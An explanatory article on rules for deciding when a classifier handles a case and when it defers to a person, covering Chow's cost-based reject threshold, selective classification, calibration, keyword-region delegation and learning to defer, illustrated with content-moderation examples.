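# Deferring to a human by predicted probability or by input region

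## When a model decides and when a person does

Deferral is an arrangement in which a machine-learning model decides some cases and passes the others to a person. A diagnostic model, for example, might handle the clear scans and leave the doubtful ones to a doctor. This requires a deferral rule (also called a rejector), a function that assigns each case to the model or the person. Some rules use the model's confidence in its prediction for the case. Others use the kind of case, and let the model decide only the kinds on which it has proved reliable.

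Comment moderation shows why someone would want such a rule. Reddit is a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits, which rely largely on volunteer moderators. Comments that users report go into a moderation queue. For *In the Queue*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators who together oversee more than 400 subreddits. Some work through the queue as a daily checklist, some look in it for patterns across the community, and many find that it gives them too little information. On the largest platforms, moderators could not read everything. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put the content produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter at hundreds of billions of pieces. Even two hundred billion would be more than two billion a day. Meta removed less than 1% of the content for breaking its policies.

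Handing the whole job to a model can go badly too. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) mention in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* that they once let a version of their toxicity model report comments on a live subreddit. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

A hypothetical baking forum receives 10,000 comments a day, but its moderators can read only about 1,500, so somebody has to choose which ones they read.

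### The parts of the problem

Each comment is an input, *x*, and its label, *y*, is the correct answer to whether it breaks the forum's rules. A classifier is a model that takes *x* and returns a predicted probability for each possible label. If it gives "breaks the rules" a probability of 0.97, it gives "acceptable" 0.03. The classifier's answer is the label with the higher probability, and its confidence is that probability. So if a comment has a 0.03 predicted probability of breaking the rules, the classifier's answer is "acceptable", with confidence 0.97. With two labels, confidence is never below 0.5.

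Like the classifier, the person supplies a label that can be wrong, but the person may have private information that is available to neither the classifier nor the deferral rule. For example, a moderator may know that two members trading insults are old friends. Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, represent this information with a variable, *W*, that only the human experts observe. Because of this information, they doubt that one could simply replace the experts with a second model trained to imitate them.

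Coverage and precision describe how the split is working. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides alone. If the forum's classifier removes 600 comments, leaves 8,000 up and passes 1,400 to the moderators, coverage is 86%. (Lai and colleagues use the word slightly differently, for the number of comments that a rule covers.) Precision is the share of flagged cases that deserved the flag. If 582 of the 600 removed comments did break the rules, precision is 97%. Precision doesn't measure how many of the 8,000 comments left up also broke the rules.

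*Crossmod* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2019) describes a Reddit moderation system trained on many past moderator decisions. Four moderators reviewed its output and said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, which is a precision of 95.3% if their judgments are used as the labels. Yet the existing moderation process had left 98.3% of those comments online when the paper was written.

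A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies at every value it predicts. For example, if it gives each of 1,000 comments a 0.8 chance of breaking the rules, about 800 of them should break the rules. If only 600 do, a moderator who trusted the prediction and removed all 1,000 would make 400 mistakes instead of the expected 200.

A calibrated classifier can still be useless. If one comment in ten on the forum breaks the rules, a classifier that gives every comment a probability of 0.1 matches that frequency but cannot distinguish the comments that break the rules from those that don't. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) rank this as the weakest form of calibration and matching the true probability for every input as the strongest. Most of the classifiers that matter for deferral fall between the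 two, with probabilities that are correct on average within some groups of inputs and perhaps not within others.

### Deferral, advice and combination

Much of the research on people working with models is about workflows other than deferral. Nalisnick and colleagues distinguish deferral, which they call delegation, from two of the others. In AI assistance, a person sees the model's output and then decides, as when a radiologist consults a computer-vision system before reading a scan. In combination, the person and the model each give an answer, and some procedure merges the two. Their example is a project that identified images of supernovae by pooling volunteers' classifications with a neural network's.

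Either can improve the decisions, but a person still has to look at every comment. Lai and colleagues criticize assistance in particular for this. They argue that it suits a judge's bail decisions, where a human should have the last word on each case, but does not scale to large numbers of minor decisions.

Deferral and combination can overlap. In the system that Keswani and colleagues propose, the deferral rule picks a committee for each input, which may include several human experts as well as the classifier. The classifier decides if it is the only member, but if the committee also includes humans, the system combines their answers with the classifier's.

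### Two kinds of rule

The classifier gives each comment *x* an output *f*(*x*). An output rule is a deferral rule that depends on *x* only through *f*(*x*), so it treats two comments with the same output alike, regardless of their content. The simplest output rule lets the model decide when its confidence is at least some threshold and defers to a person otherwise.

A region rule uses a set of inputs, *R*, defined by features of the inputs themselves, such as all comments that contain a given word. The model decides when *x* is in *R*, and a person decides when it is not. The output *f*(*x*) does not affect who decides, but it determines what happens to a comment inside *R*. *R* is a trustworthy region when there is reason to think the model's decisions in it are reliable enough to stand without review.

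Suppose the baking forum tries one rule of each kind. The output rule has a threshold of 0.95. The region rule lets the model decide on comments that contain the word "idiot", and the model removes any of these whose predicted probability of breaking the forum's rules is above 0.5.

| Comment | Predicted probability of breaking the rules | Output rule | Region rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Only an idiot would post this." | 0.97 | Model removes it | Model removes it |
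| "Crawl back under your rock." | 0.97 | Model removes it | Person decides |
| "I felt like an idiot when the loaf sank." | 0.30 | Person decides | Model leaves it up |
| "Which flour did you use?" | 0.01 | Model leaves it up | Person decides |

The output rule cannot separate the two insults because they have the same predicted probability. The region rule can, since only one contains the word. It also sends a harmless question about flour to a moderator, which seems unnecessary, and a forum would need many more regions for decent coverage. The classifier is fairly unsure about the sunken loaf comment, at 0.30, but the region rule still accepts its answer because it has done well on other comments with that word.

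In a sense, every output rule also defines a region. The output is computed from the input, so the comments on which confidence reaches 0.95 form a set, and Nalisnick and colleagues treat confidence as one possible way of grouping inputs. But the moderators have no description of that set that they could apply without running the model, and the set changes when the classifier is retrained. The set of comments containing "idiot" stays the same after retraining, although the reason for trusting the model on those comments may no longer hold.

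Output rules often use a score instead of a probability. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) ran Reddit comments through 97 classifiers, one per subreddit, and counted how many flagged each comment. Comments flagged by 80 or more went to human annotators. A score of 80 out of 97, or 82%, does not guarantee that 82% of such comments break a norm, and the researchers did not assume that it did. They set the cutoff low to miss few violations and relied on the annotators to remove false positives. One researcher then labelled 1,000 comments by hand, including 400 from below the cutoff, and found a low rate of missed violations. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) applied the same kind of count, with 100 classifiers, to about two million removed comments to find violations that most of Reddit would agree on.

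The plainest example of a region rule is conditional delegation, which Lai and colleagues built and tested. Before deployment, people look at how the model handles comments containing some keyword. If it does well, they add the keyword to a list. When a comment contains a listed keyword and the model predicts that it is toxic, the system reports it. This resembles how Reddit moderators already use AutoModerator, a tool that can report or delete every comment containing a chosen word. AutoModerator alone can't tell an attack from friendly swearing, so conditional delegation uses the model's prediction for that. In the general scheme, comments outside the trustworthy regions (here, those without a listed keyword) go to manual review or to a different model. In the study, the system took no action on them, just as AutoModerator takes none on comments that match no rule.

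### Where the contrast comes from, and what it runs together

In their survey of related work, Lai and colleagues wrote that earlier research had discussed delegation "based on predicted outputs (e.g., predicted probability)", whereas they looked for trustworthy regions "in the input space". They cited two works for the earlier approach, *Crossmod* and the paper by Keswani and colleagues.

*Crossmod* fits the description reasonably well, since its recommendations come from scores that an ensemble of classifiers assigns to comments. The paper by Keswani and colleagues fits less well. Its abstract describes deferring to experts where "the classifier has low confidence", but they define the deferral rule as a function *D*(*X*) of the input's features and train it to find the inputs on which an expert is likely to be more accurate than the classifier. The training algorithm therefore searches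 the input space, though nobody lists the regions it finds, and the resulting rule does not depend simply on whether the classifier's confidence is low.

The confusion is easy to fall into, because the contrast between outputs and input space bundles together three questions that have separate answers.

The two kinds of rule are defined by the information they use, the model's output or its input, but some rules mix the two. Some rules defer when the person's estimated chance of being right is higher than the model's confidence. Such a rule is still an output rule if the estimate is a single fixed figure, such as a moderator's overall accuracy. If the estimate varies from comment to comment, it has to be computed from the input, so the rule uses both. Lai and colleagues suggest studying delegation based on inputs and outputs together.

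Rules for deferring also differ in how much is settled before deployment. A moderator who fixes a threshold of 0.95 beforehand has acted in advance, as had the researchers who chose 80 out of 97. Lai and colleagues stress this kind of advance control as a feature of their approach, in contrast to earlier systems that had people react to model outputs. The keyword list does let its writer search old comments to see what sort of thing the model will handle, before it has scored any of them. If the baking forum instead sent its moderators the 1,500 comments with the lowest confidence each day, the cutoff would depend on that day's queue, and no one could state it beforehand.

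People wrote the keyword lists and picked the cutoff of 80, but a rule can also be learned from data. Keswani and colleagues learn theirs from past cases that have both the experts' answers and the true labels, using gradient descent, which adjusts a model step by step to reduce its errors. In Reddit's newer Rules Hub, a large language model judges whether a post goes against the intent of a subreddit's rule, whereas AutoModerator matches words and patterns (Android Authority, 2026). The moderators still decide whether suspected violations are removed automatically or wait for review.

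The experiment by Lai and colleagues compared human-written keyword regions with the model acting alone and with keyword rules that used no model. No group of participants set a probability threshold, and none received regions from an algorithm. If the human-written regions do better than the model alone, the reason could be the use of regions or what their writers knew about insults. A designer would build a different system depending on which explanation is right.

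## Deferring when the predicted probability is low

The baking forum's threshold of 0.95 was a guess. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, showed in 1957 how to calculate one. Chow was working on machines that read characters printed in magnetic ink on checks and other business documents. Worn printing can make one digit resemble another, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. In a second paper, from 1970, Chow explained that rejected characters would be rescanned or inspected by hand. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

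### Setting the threshold from costs

Let *p* be the classifier's confidence on a given comment, and assume for now, as Chow did, that the classifier's probabilities are the true ones. The loss is 1 if the classifier decides wrongly, 0 if it decides correctly, and *c* on average if the comment goes to a person.

If the model answers with the most probable label, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. No other label does better, because no other label is more likely to be right. The person should therefore get the comment when

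1 − *p* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*.

A day's cost is the sum of the costs of its comments, and the choice for one comment doesn't change the cost of another. Taking the lower-cost option for each comment, which is Chow's rule, therefore minimizes the day's cost. If right answers have a cost too, Chow (1970) replaces *c* with (cost of a rejection − cost of a right answer) / (cost of an error − cost of a right answer).

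Suppose the forum's moderators get 12% of comments wrong. A mistake counts as a loss of 1, and the time to read one comment counts as a loss of 0.03, so they would read about 33 comments to prevent one mistake. Then *c* = 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15, and the threshold is 0.85. The model removes the insult, which has a 0.97 probability of breaking the rules, because removing it has an expected loss of only 0.03. The comment about the sunken loaf, at 0.30, goes to a moderator because leaving it up has an expected loss of 0.30, which is more than *c*. The moderators get every comment whose probability of breaking the rules is between 0.15 and 0.85. If *c* were 0.5 or more, they would get none, because confidence with two labels never falls below 0.5.

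Chow's 1957 paper allows a separate loss for each kind of mistake, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. Suppose the forum assigns a loss of 3 to wrongly removing a comment, 1 to wrongly leaving one up, and still 0.15 to handing one over. If a comment breaks the rules with probability *q*, removing it has an expected loss of 3(1 − *q*), which is below 0.15 only when *q* is above 0.95. Leaving it up has an expected loss of *q*, which is below 0.15 only when the probability that the comment follows the rules is above 0.85. The forum therefore needs two confidence thresholds, 0.95 for removing and 0.85 for leaving up, rather than a single cutoff.

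If all errors are equally bad, it makes no difference at the threshold which option is used. Of 100 comments with a confidence of 0.85, the model would get 15 wrong, while the moderators would get 12 wrong and spend time worth another 3 errors. Chow proved a general version of this in 1970: when the threshold is 1 − *t*, rejecting slightly more cases removes errors at a rate of *t* per extra rejection. Each extra rejection therefore removes fewer errors as the threshold rises.

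One of Chow's examples shows how much the rule can help. Two kinds of pattern are equally common, and the machine classifies each case from a single measurement, which follows a bell curve for each kind. If the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart, Chow's formulas give about 1,587 errors in 10,000 cases when the machine decides everything. With a threshold of 0.85, it rejects about 4,163 cases, decides the other 5,837 and gets 309 of those wrong. If people with the forum moderators' error rate and time per case decided the rejected cases, they would add 500 errors and 125 units of time. Adding errors and time gives a total of about 934, compared with 1,587 for the machine alone and 1,500 for people alone.

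The machine's error rate on the cases it keeps is 5.3% here. This is well below the 15% risk the threshold allows on any single case, because most of the cases the machine keeps are much clearer than the ones near the threshold.

### Error against coverage

Often nobody can give *c* a value, because it is hard to say how many minutes of a volunteer's time a wrongly deleted comment is worth. According to *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), operators usually fix an error budget instead, such as 5%, and look for the highest coverage within it. In 1957, Chow solved the closely related problem of which cases to reject when only a fixed share can be rejected. The solution is again to reject the cases with the lowest confidence, and only the way of choosing the threshold changes.

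Machine-learning researchers now study the problem as selective classification. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines a selective classifier as a function *f* that predicts a label and a function *g* that determines whether the system returns the prediction. In practice, *g* compares a confidence score with a threshold. El-Yaniv and Wiener worked out much of the theory of trading coverage for accuracy in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv applied selective classification to deep neural networks in 2017. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) credits the 2017 work and a 2016 paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel for the popular method of using the classifier's own confidence as the score.

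Selective risk is the error rate on the cases the model keeps. Moving the threshold changes both selective risk and coverage, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve. Suppose the baking forum's classifier produces only four levels of confidence, and the moderators have checked how often it is right at each level.

| Reported confidence | Comments a day | Share the classifier gets right | Coverage if the model decides this row and those above | Selective risk at that coverage |
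|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 6,500 | 98% | 65% | 2.0% |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 90% | 85% | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 900 | 80% | 94% | 5.4% |
| 0.70 | 600 | 60% | 100% | 7.5% |

With an error budget of 5%, the forum should let the model decide the comments in the top two rows. That leaves 1,500 for the moderators, which is as many as they can read. If they could read only 600, the model would also have to decide the third row, and the forum would exceed its error budget. It would be accepting a 20% risk of error on each third-row comment to save a moderator from reading it, in effect valuing the moderator's attention at more than 0.20 errors per comment.

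Four levels of confidence give only four points on the curve. To reach 90% coverage, the forum would have to split the third row at random. The same is true of an example in Chow's 1970 paper, where a machine can either err on one case in eight and reject none, or make no errors and reject three in eight. It can reach the combinations in between only by randomizing.

The curve also depends on how many comments the moderators checked. If they check 200 and find 8 mistakes, the measured error rate is 4%, but the true rate could easily be above 5%. Some methods include a margin for this uncertainty. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies selective prediction to identifying molecules from their mass spectra. Its algorithm takes a target risk and a confidence parameter and returns a threshold.

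Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. This can mislead. *When should we trust the annotation?* points out that the area depends on the classifier's overall error rate as well as on how well the score ranks the cases. The forum's classifier has an area of about 0.027. A classifier that was wrong on 2% of all comments and assigned its confidence at random would have a flat curve and an area of 0.020. It would have the better area and would make fewer errors if it decided every comment itself, but its confidence would be useless for choosing which comments to hand over.

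Areas from different papers may not be comparable either. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) divides the area by the width of the coverage range it measured, which makes its values slightly larger than undivided ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes a newer measure that weights each point by its coverage, so performance on a small, easy fraction of the cases counts for less.

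The Pap smear study calls the highest calibrated class probability the standard baseline, and uses it to decide which predictions to keep and which to defer. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* lists alternatives including deep ensembles, which combine several models trained from different starting points, and a method that combines versions of one model saved during training. Both take more computation than using a single probability.

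None of these curves counts the human's mistakes. Selective classification doesn't cover what happens after the model withholds its answer, so a selective risk of 3.9% describes only the 8,500 comments that the model decided. If the moderators get 12% of their 1,500 wrong, the forum makes 330 + 180 = 510 mistakes a day, an error rate of 5.1%.

### The level of the scores and their order

The classifier in the table is overconfident in every row. If the forum uses the 0.85 threshold it calculated from costs, the model will classify the comments with a reported confidence of 0.90 itself. It gets 20% of these wrong, at a cost of 900 × 0.20 = 180 a day. Deferring them to a human would cost 900 × 0.15 = 135.

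The forum can fix this by recalibrating, which replaces the four reported values with the observed frequencies of 0.98, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60. A threshold of 0.85 then sends the third row to the moderators. But the rows stay in the same order, so the last two columns of the table don't change, and the forum has the same combinations of coverage and error to choose from. If the forum had picked its threshold from the curve to begin with, recalibration would have changed the threshold's value but not the forum's decisions.

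Calculating a threshold from costs requires calibrated probabilities, but a good trade-off between coverage and error requires only that riskier cases get lower scores. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* states that performance depends on how well the score ranks inputs by their likely correctness. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) uses the same fact to prove that a rejection rule based on a ratio of probability densities, instead of on confidence, makes the same decisions as Chow's rule. The decisions match because the ratio is a monotone function of the quantity in Chow's rule.

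Even the cost calculation doesn't need accurate probabilities everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability falls. With *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

A forum that wants to know its error rate without checking any comments does need the level of the model's confidence to be right on every comment the model keeps. Chow noted in 1970 that one can calculate the errors from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without labels. This amounts to adding up 1 − *p* over the cases the model keeps. For the top two rows of the table, the reported confidences give 65 + 100 = 165 mistakes a day, but the real number is 330. Fukunaga and Kessell (1972) tested this kind of estimate on bell-shaped distributions whose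 parameters had to be estimated from samples. The estimate was too low, by an amount that depended on the number of samples per dimension of the data.

Errors in the probabilities can also put cases in the wrong order for deferral. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper from 2000, shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. This could help if, for example, the forum's classifier is overconfident when it answers "breaks the rules" and underconfident when it answers "acceptable". A removal at 0.90 might then be more likely to be wrong than an approval at 0.85, but a single threshold would defer the approval first. Separate thresholds did better in tests on remote-sensing images. They can't help when cases with the same answer and score differ in risk, a problem that comes up again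 with calibration over groups.

Some common recalibration methods can change the order of inputs by confidence. Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two labels this preserves the order, but with three it may not. Suppose one input has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. The first has the higher confidence. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives the first input a confidence of 0.51 and the second 0.63.

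Mixing scores from models with different temperatures can also change the order. The Pap smear study trained and tested on five splits of its data, with a separate temperature for each. It warns that the area under a curve drawn from all five sets of predictions together can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate areas. A forum would have the same problem if it put scores from two classifiers in one queue.

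### The same cost for every case

Chow's rule also assumes that *c*, the cost of deferring to a person, is the same for every case. The forum's *c* of 0.15 is an average, and both of its parts can vary. A long argument takes more time to read than a one-line insult, and moderators judge some comments better than others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule for a *c*(*x*) that depends on the input. The threshold becomes 1 − *c*(*x*), so the model might decide one comment at a confidence of 0.80 and defer another at 0.90. If *c*(*x*) is not known, we can't tell from the model's confidence alone who should decide.

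Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied this assumption for a cascade, in which one model passes hard cases to another that takes more compute. They prove that deferring when the first model's true probability of being right falls below a threshold is optimal if the second model has the same chance of error on every input. A weaker condition is also enough, namely that sorting the cases by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as sorting them by its advantage over the second. This may still hold if a moderator does slightly worse on the comments that the classifier is also likely to get wrong. It probably won't if the moderator is excellent at some of those comments and very poor at others, and the deferral rule then has to estimate the moderator's accuracy as well as the classifier's.

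### Agreement between classifiers as a score

*Crossmod*, the Reddit moderation system, gets its score from an ensemble of classifiers. The ensemble draws on moderator decisions from many communities, an approach its designers call cross-community learning. Before designing the system, they interviewed 11 moderators from 10 subreddits about the limits of their existing tools.

The same research group had used such an ensemble before, in *The Internet's Hidden Rules* (Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues, 2018), where they trained 100 classifiers, each on the removals from a single subreddit. In *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, each classifier predicts whether a moderator would remove a given comment if it were posted on that classifier's subreddit. The agreement score is the number of classifiers that predict a removal.

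Users of the score differ in how they treat comments above the threshold. *Crossmod* flags them as recommendations for removal. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* sent comments that reached the cutoff to human annotators and counted the rest as acceptable without further review. This follows only half of Chow's rule, because the classifiers could clear a comment on their own, but a person still had to review a comment however many of them voted to remove it.

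The evaluation of *Crossmod* used simulated real-time conversations from two subreddits with more than 10 million subscribers each. Against the moderators' judgments, the system had an accuracy of 86% and a recall of over 87.5%, so it caught at least seven in eight of the comments they would have removed. If these figures and the precision of 95.3% all describe the same set of comments, roughly four in five of those comments or more must have deserved removal. The share on the baking forum is one in ten, so the accuracy and recall there could be quite different. The figures also cover only one setting of the system, and a moderator who wanted fewer missed violations would need the whole curve to see how many more false alarms to expect.

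Agreement between models is an uncalibrated substitute for a probability. A score of 90 out of 100 means that a comment would probably be unwelcome in most of the communities the classifiers learned from, but the forum needs the probability that the comment breaks its own rules. A comment that only a strict history forum would remove might get three votes, even though it almost certainly breaks that forum's rules. The classifiers can also share mistakes. If most of them learned to treat "idiot" as an insult, they may agree about the sunken loaf comment and all be wrong, and counting more votes would not reveal the error.

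The score can still rank comments usefully, and a community that chose its cutoff from a curve would need only that ranking. To apply Chow's costs, it would have to label a sample of its own comments at several levels of agreement and replace each level with the share that broke the rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* used a similar sample to check its cutoff of 80 votes. The sample included comments from below the cutoff and 200 from each of three bands: 80 to 84 votes, 85 to 89, and 90 or more.

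## Learning to defer by comparing the model with the person

The baking forum's moderators get 12% of comments wrong overall, but they might be almost always right about quarrels between regulars and often wrong about health claims. Chow's rule can't take this difference into account, because it applies the same penalty to every deferral. If the forum could estimate its moderators' accuracy on each comment, it could send them more of the quarrels and fewer of the health claims.

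### The error of the whole system

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, built this idea into training and called it learning to defer. In their setup a model either answers or passes the case to a decision-maker whose behavior the designers can't change. Let *s* be 1 when the model passes and 0 when it answers. The older approach, rejection learning, minimizes the sum over all training cases of

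(1 − *s*) × (the model's loss) + *s* × (a fixed charge).

Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed charge with the loss that the person actually incurred on that case:

(1 − *s*) × (the model's loss) + *s* × (the person's loss).

The summed loss now measures errors in the system's final answers, whether they come from the model or the person. A designer can still add a fixed penalty for using the person's time. If the person's loss is the same on every case, the two objectives are equivalent for a suitable penalty, so rejection learning is a special case of learning to defer.

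Their example is a model that detects melanoma and does badly on the kind that lacks pigment. Rejection learning would teach it to pass those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

Records of real decisions were hard to get, so Madras and colleagues simulated the decision-maker with a second classifier that had one piece of information the model lacked. They used two datasets, one on whether criminal defendants reoffend and one on patients' health. In one scenario, they made the simulated person inconsistent by flipping its answers 30% of the time for defendants below the mean age and, in the health data, for men. The simulated person was then less accurate overall than the model. At every deferral rate, the system that learned to defer was still more accurate than the one trained by rejection learning, and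 the best versions beat both the model alone and the simulated person alone. They did this by deferring more cases from the groups on which the simulated person was reliable.

With two thresholds on the model's score, a younger and an older defendant with equal scores would have been treated the same way, even though the simulated person judged older defendants more reliably. Madras and colleagues therefore used a deferral rule for this scenario that depended on both the input and the model's output.

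### The comparison rule

The forum's penalty of 0.15 for a deferral combined 0.12 for the moderators' mistakes with 0.03 for their time. To compare the model with the person, we separate these two parts. For a comment *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the chance that the model's answer is right, *h*(*x*) the chance that a moderator's answer is right, and *a* the penalty for asking.

If the model decides, the expected loss is 1 − *p*(*x*). If a moderator decides, it is 1 − *h*(*x*) + *a*. The moderator is the cheaper choice when

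*h*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) > *a*.

The forum should defer when the moderator's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than the cost of asking. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that, for two fixed decision-makers, no other rule has a lower expected loss. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) had earlier covered the case where asking is free.

Suppose one regular calls another a heretic for baking with margarine. The classifier's confidence is 0.90, but the moderators know these two and are right about such remarks 99% of the time. The difference of 0.09 is more than 0.03, so a moderator should decide. Another comment recommends raw dough for stomach ulcers. The classifier's confidence is 0.80, but the moderators are right about health claims 70% of the time, so the model should decide. If the classifier's confidence is accurate, Chow's threshold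 of 0.85 makes the wrong choice for both comments, because it leaves the first to the model and sends the second to a moderator.

A wrong choice does more harm when the two options differ more in expected loss. Leaving the margarine comment with the model adds 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06 to the expected loss, and sending the dough comment to a moderator adds 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. Where the two options are nearly equal, a mistaken deferral adds almost nothing, so a rule can be inaccurate there and still do well overall.

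The rule can compute *h*(*x*) only from the information it has about the comment. If the moderators have private information, *h*(*x*) averages over everything they might know.

### When a plain threshold is enough

The same inequality means deferring when *p*(*x*) is below *h*(*x*) − *a*. If the moderators are right 88% of the time on every comment, this is the familiar threshold of 0.85. A confidence threshold can also work when their accuracy varies, if sorting the cases by the model's chance of being right gives the same order as sorting them by its advantage over the person. This is the ordering condition of Jitkrittum and colleagues. Here are four comments and two possible teams of moderators.

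| Model's chance of being right | Team A's chance | Gain from asking A | Team B's chance | Gain from asking B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.08 | 0.97 | +0.17 |
| 0.90 | 0.92 | +0.02 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| 0.98 | 0.95 | −0.03 | 0.99 | +0.01 |

With Team A, the gain from asking shrinks as the model's confidence grows, because the team's accuracy rises considerably but more slowly than the model's. A threshold therefore hands over the comments in the right order. With Team B, a threshold gets the order wrong. If the team has time for only one comment, a threshold sends the one where the model's confidence is 0.60, which makes the result slightly worse. The comparison rule sends the one at 0.80, for a gain of 0.17.

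The condition is stricter than the table suggests, because it also requires any two comments with the same *p*(*x*) to have the same *h*(*x*). Moderators must be equally accurate on all comments that the model is equally likely to get right, which seems unlikely if they have specialities.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested how well confidence-based deferral works when the larger model is a specialist. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A small model trained on every class could pass a photograph to a larger model, which had trained on all the dog pictures (119 classes) and on some share of the rest. When that share was 100%, both models were generalists, and taking the larger model's confidence into account brought little improvement over looking only at the small model's. When they cut the share to 4% and to 2%, the larger model became a dog specialist, and confidence-based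 deferral did clearly worse than comparing the two models' confidences. Because it looks only at the small model's confidence, it would pass on a hard photograph of a teapot as readily as a hard photograph of a dog.

That comparison isn't practical because it requires running the larger model on every photograph to decide whether to use it. A forum would have the same problem if moderators had to read each comment before the system could decide whether to send it to them. So the researchers also trained a small network to predict the larger model's advantage from the small model's output. In one version, the training target was 1 if only the larger model was right, −1 if only the small one was right, and 0 otherwise. These learned rules beat confidence-based deferral in the specialist setting, especially when the system sent few photographs to the larger model.

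Learned rules also did better in two other settings. In one, Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of 100 classes. Confidence-based deferral wasted deferrals on images from those classes, where the larger model did no better than the small one, while the learned rules could leave those images with the small model. In the other, some classes had only 50 training images each instead of 500, and the test set had equal numbers of images from each class. The larger model did better on the rare classes, and a learned rule deferred more of their images to it. Learned rules gained little or nothing when both models were good across all classes.

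Learned rules can also overfit by picking up accidents of their training data. When the dog specialist had seen 8% of the other pictures, its advantage was harder to predict. One learned rule then did well on its training data but not on new photographs, even though its network was small, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units.

All of these tests used a model, not a person, as the second decision-maker. Researchers can run a model on as many validation images as they like, while a forum has only the decisions its moderators have made, and moderators are inconsistent when tired. Overfitting is probably at least as much of a problem for a forum.

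The learned rules used only the small model's list of probabilities, not the photographs. With many classes, that list carries a good deal of information about the picture. For example, probability spread over six breeds of terrier suggests a dog. With two labels, the list is equivalent to a single number. On the baking forum, a rule of this kind could treat comments at 0.70 differently from comments at 0.90, but it would need the text to distinguish the margarine comment from a health claim with the same score.

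### Training one network to classify and defer

Mozannar and Sontag's method uses the input itself, such as text. They train a single network with one output for each label and an extra one for "defer". Softmax turns the outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the system picks the option with the largest number.

Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) note in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that directly minimizing the number of mistakes the system makes is computationally intractable, even in simple settings. Mozannar and Sontag instead minimize a smoother substitute. For each training case, the loss is −log(share of the correct label), plus −log(share of "defer") if the person got that case right.

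To see why this leads to the comparison rule, suppose a large group of comments look identical to the network, 70% of them break the forum's rules, and the moderators are right about 90% of them. Averaged over the group, "breaks the rules" has a weight of 0.7 in the loss, "acceptable" has 0.3 and "defer" has 0.9. The loss is lowest when each option's share equals its weight divided by the total of 1.9, which gives 0.37, 0.16 and 0.47. "Defer" gets the largest share because 0.9 is more than 0.7. In general, the best share for "defer" is *h*/(1 + *h*) and the best share for the likeliest label is *p*/(1 + *h*), so "defer" gets the largest share exactly when *h* is greater than *p*.

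Researchers call a substitute loss consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the system's mistakes. The proof that this loss is consistent assumes that the network could represent any function. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that this loss and several of its successors lack a further guarantee, realizable *H*-consistency, which concerns a limited class of models *H*. If *H* contains a model that would make the team perfect, a loss with this guarantee would lead training to it, whereas training with these losses could miss it.

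The extra output also implies an estimate of the person's accuracy. If *d* is the share for "defer", then *d* = *h*/(1 + *h*), and solving for *h* gives

*h* = *d*/(1 − *d*).

A person who is always right has *h* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, so *d* should never be higher than 0.5. Softmax doesn't enforce this limit. If training leaves *d* at 0.6, the person's estimated accuracy is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, or 150%.

The decision to defer may still be correct, because it depends only on which share is largest. But a forum that charges 0.03 for asking needs the values of *h* and *p*, and a hospital may want to know how likely a deferred diagnosis is to be wrong. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated an expert who classified ten kinds of small image and was right 75% of the time on five kinds and 20% on the others. The estimated accuracy was above 1,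 which is impossible, for 39.4% of the test images. Rounding these values down to 1 made the expert look infallible on those images and left a calibration error of 7.58%, which is the average gap between the estimated accuracy and the real one.

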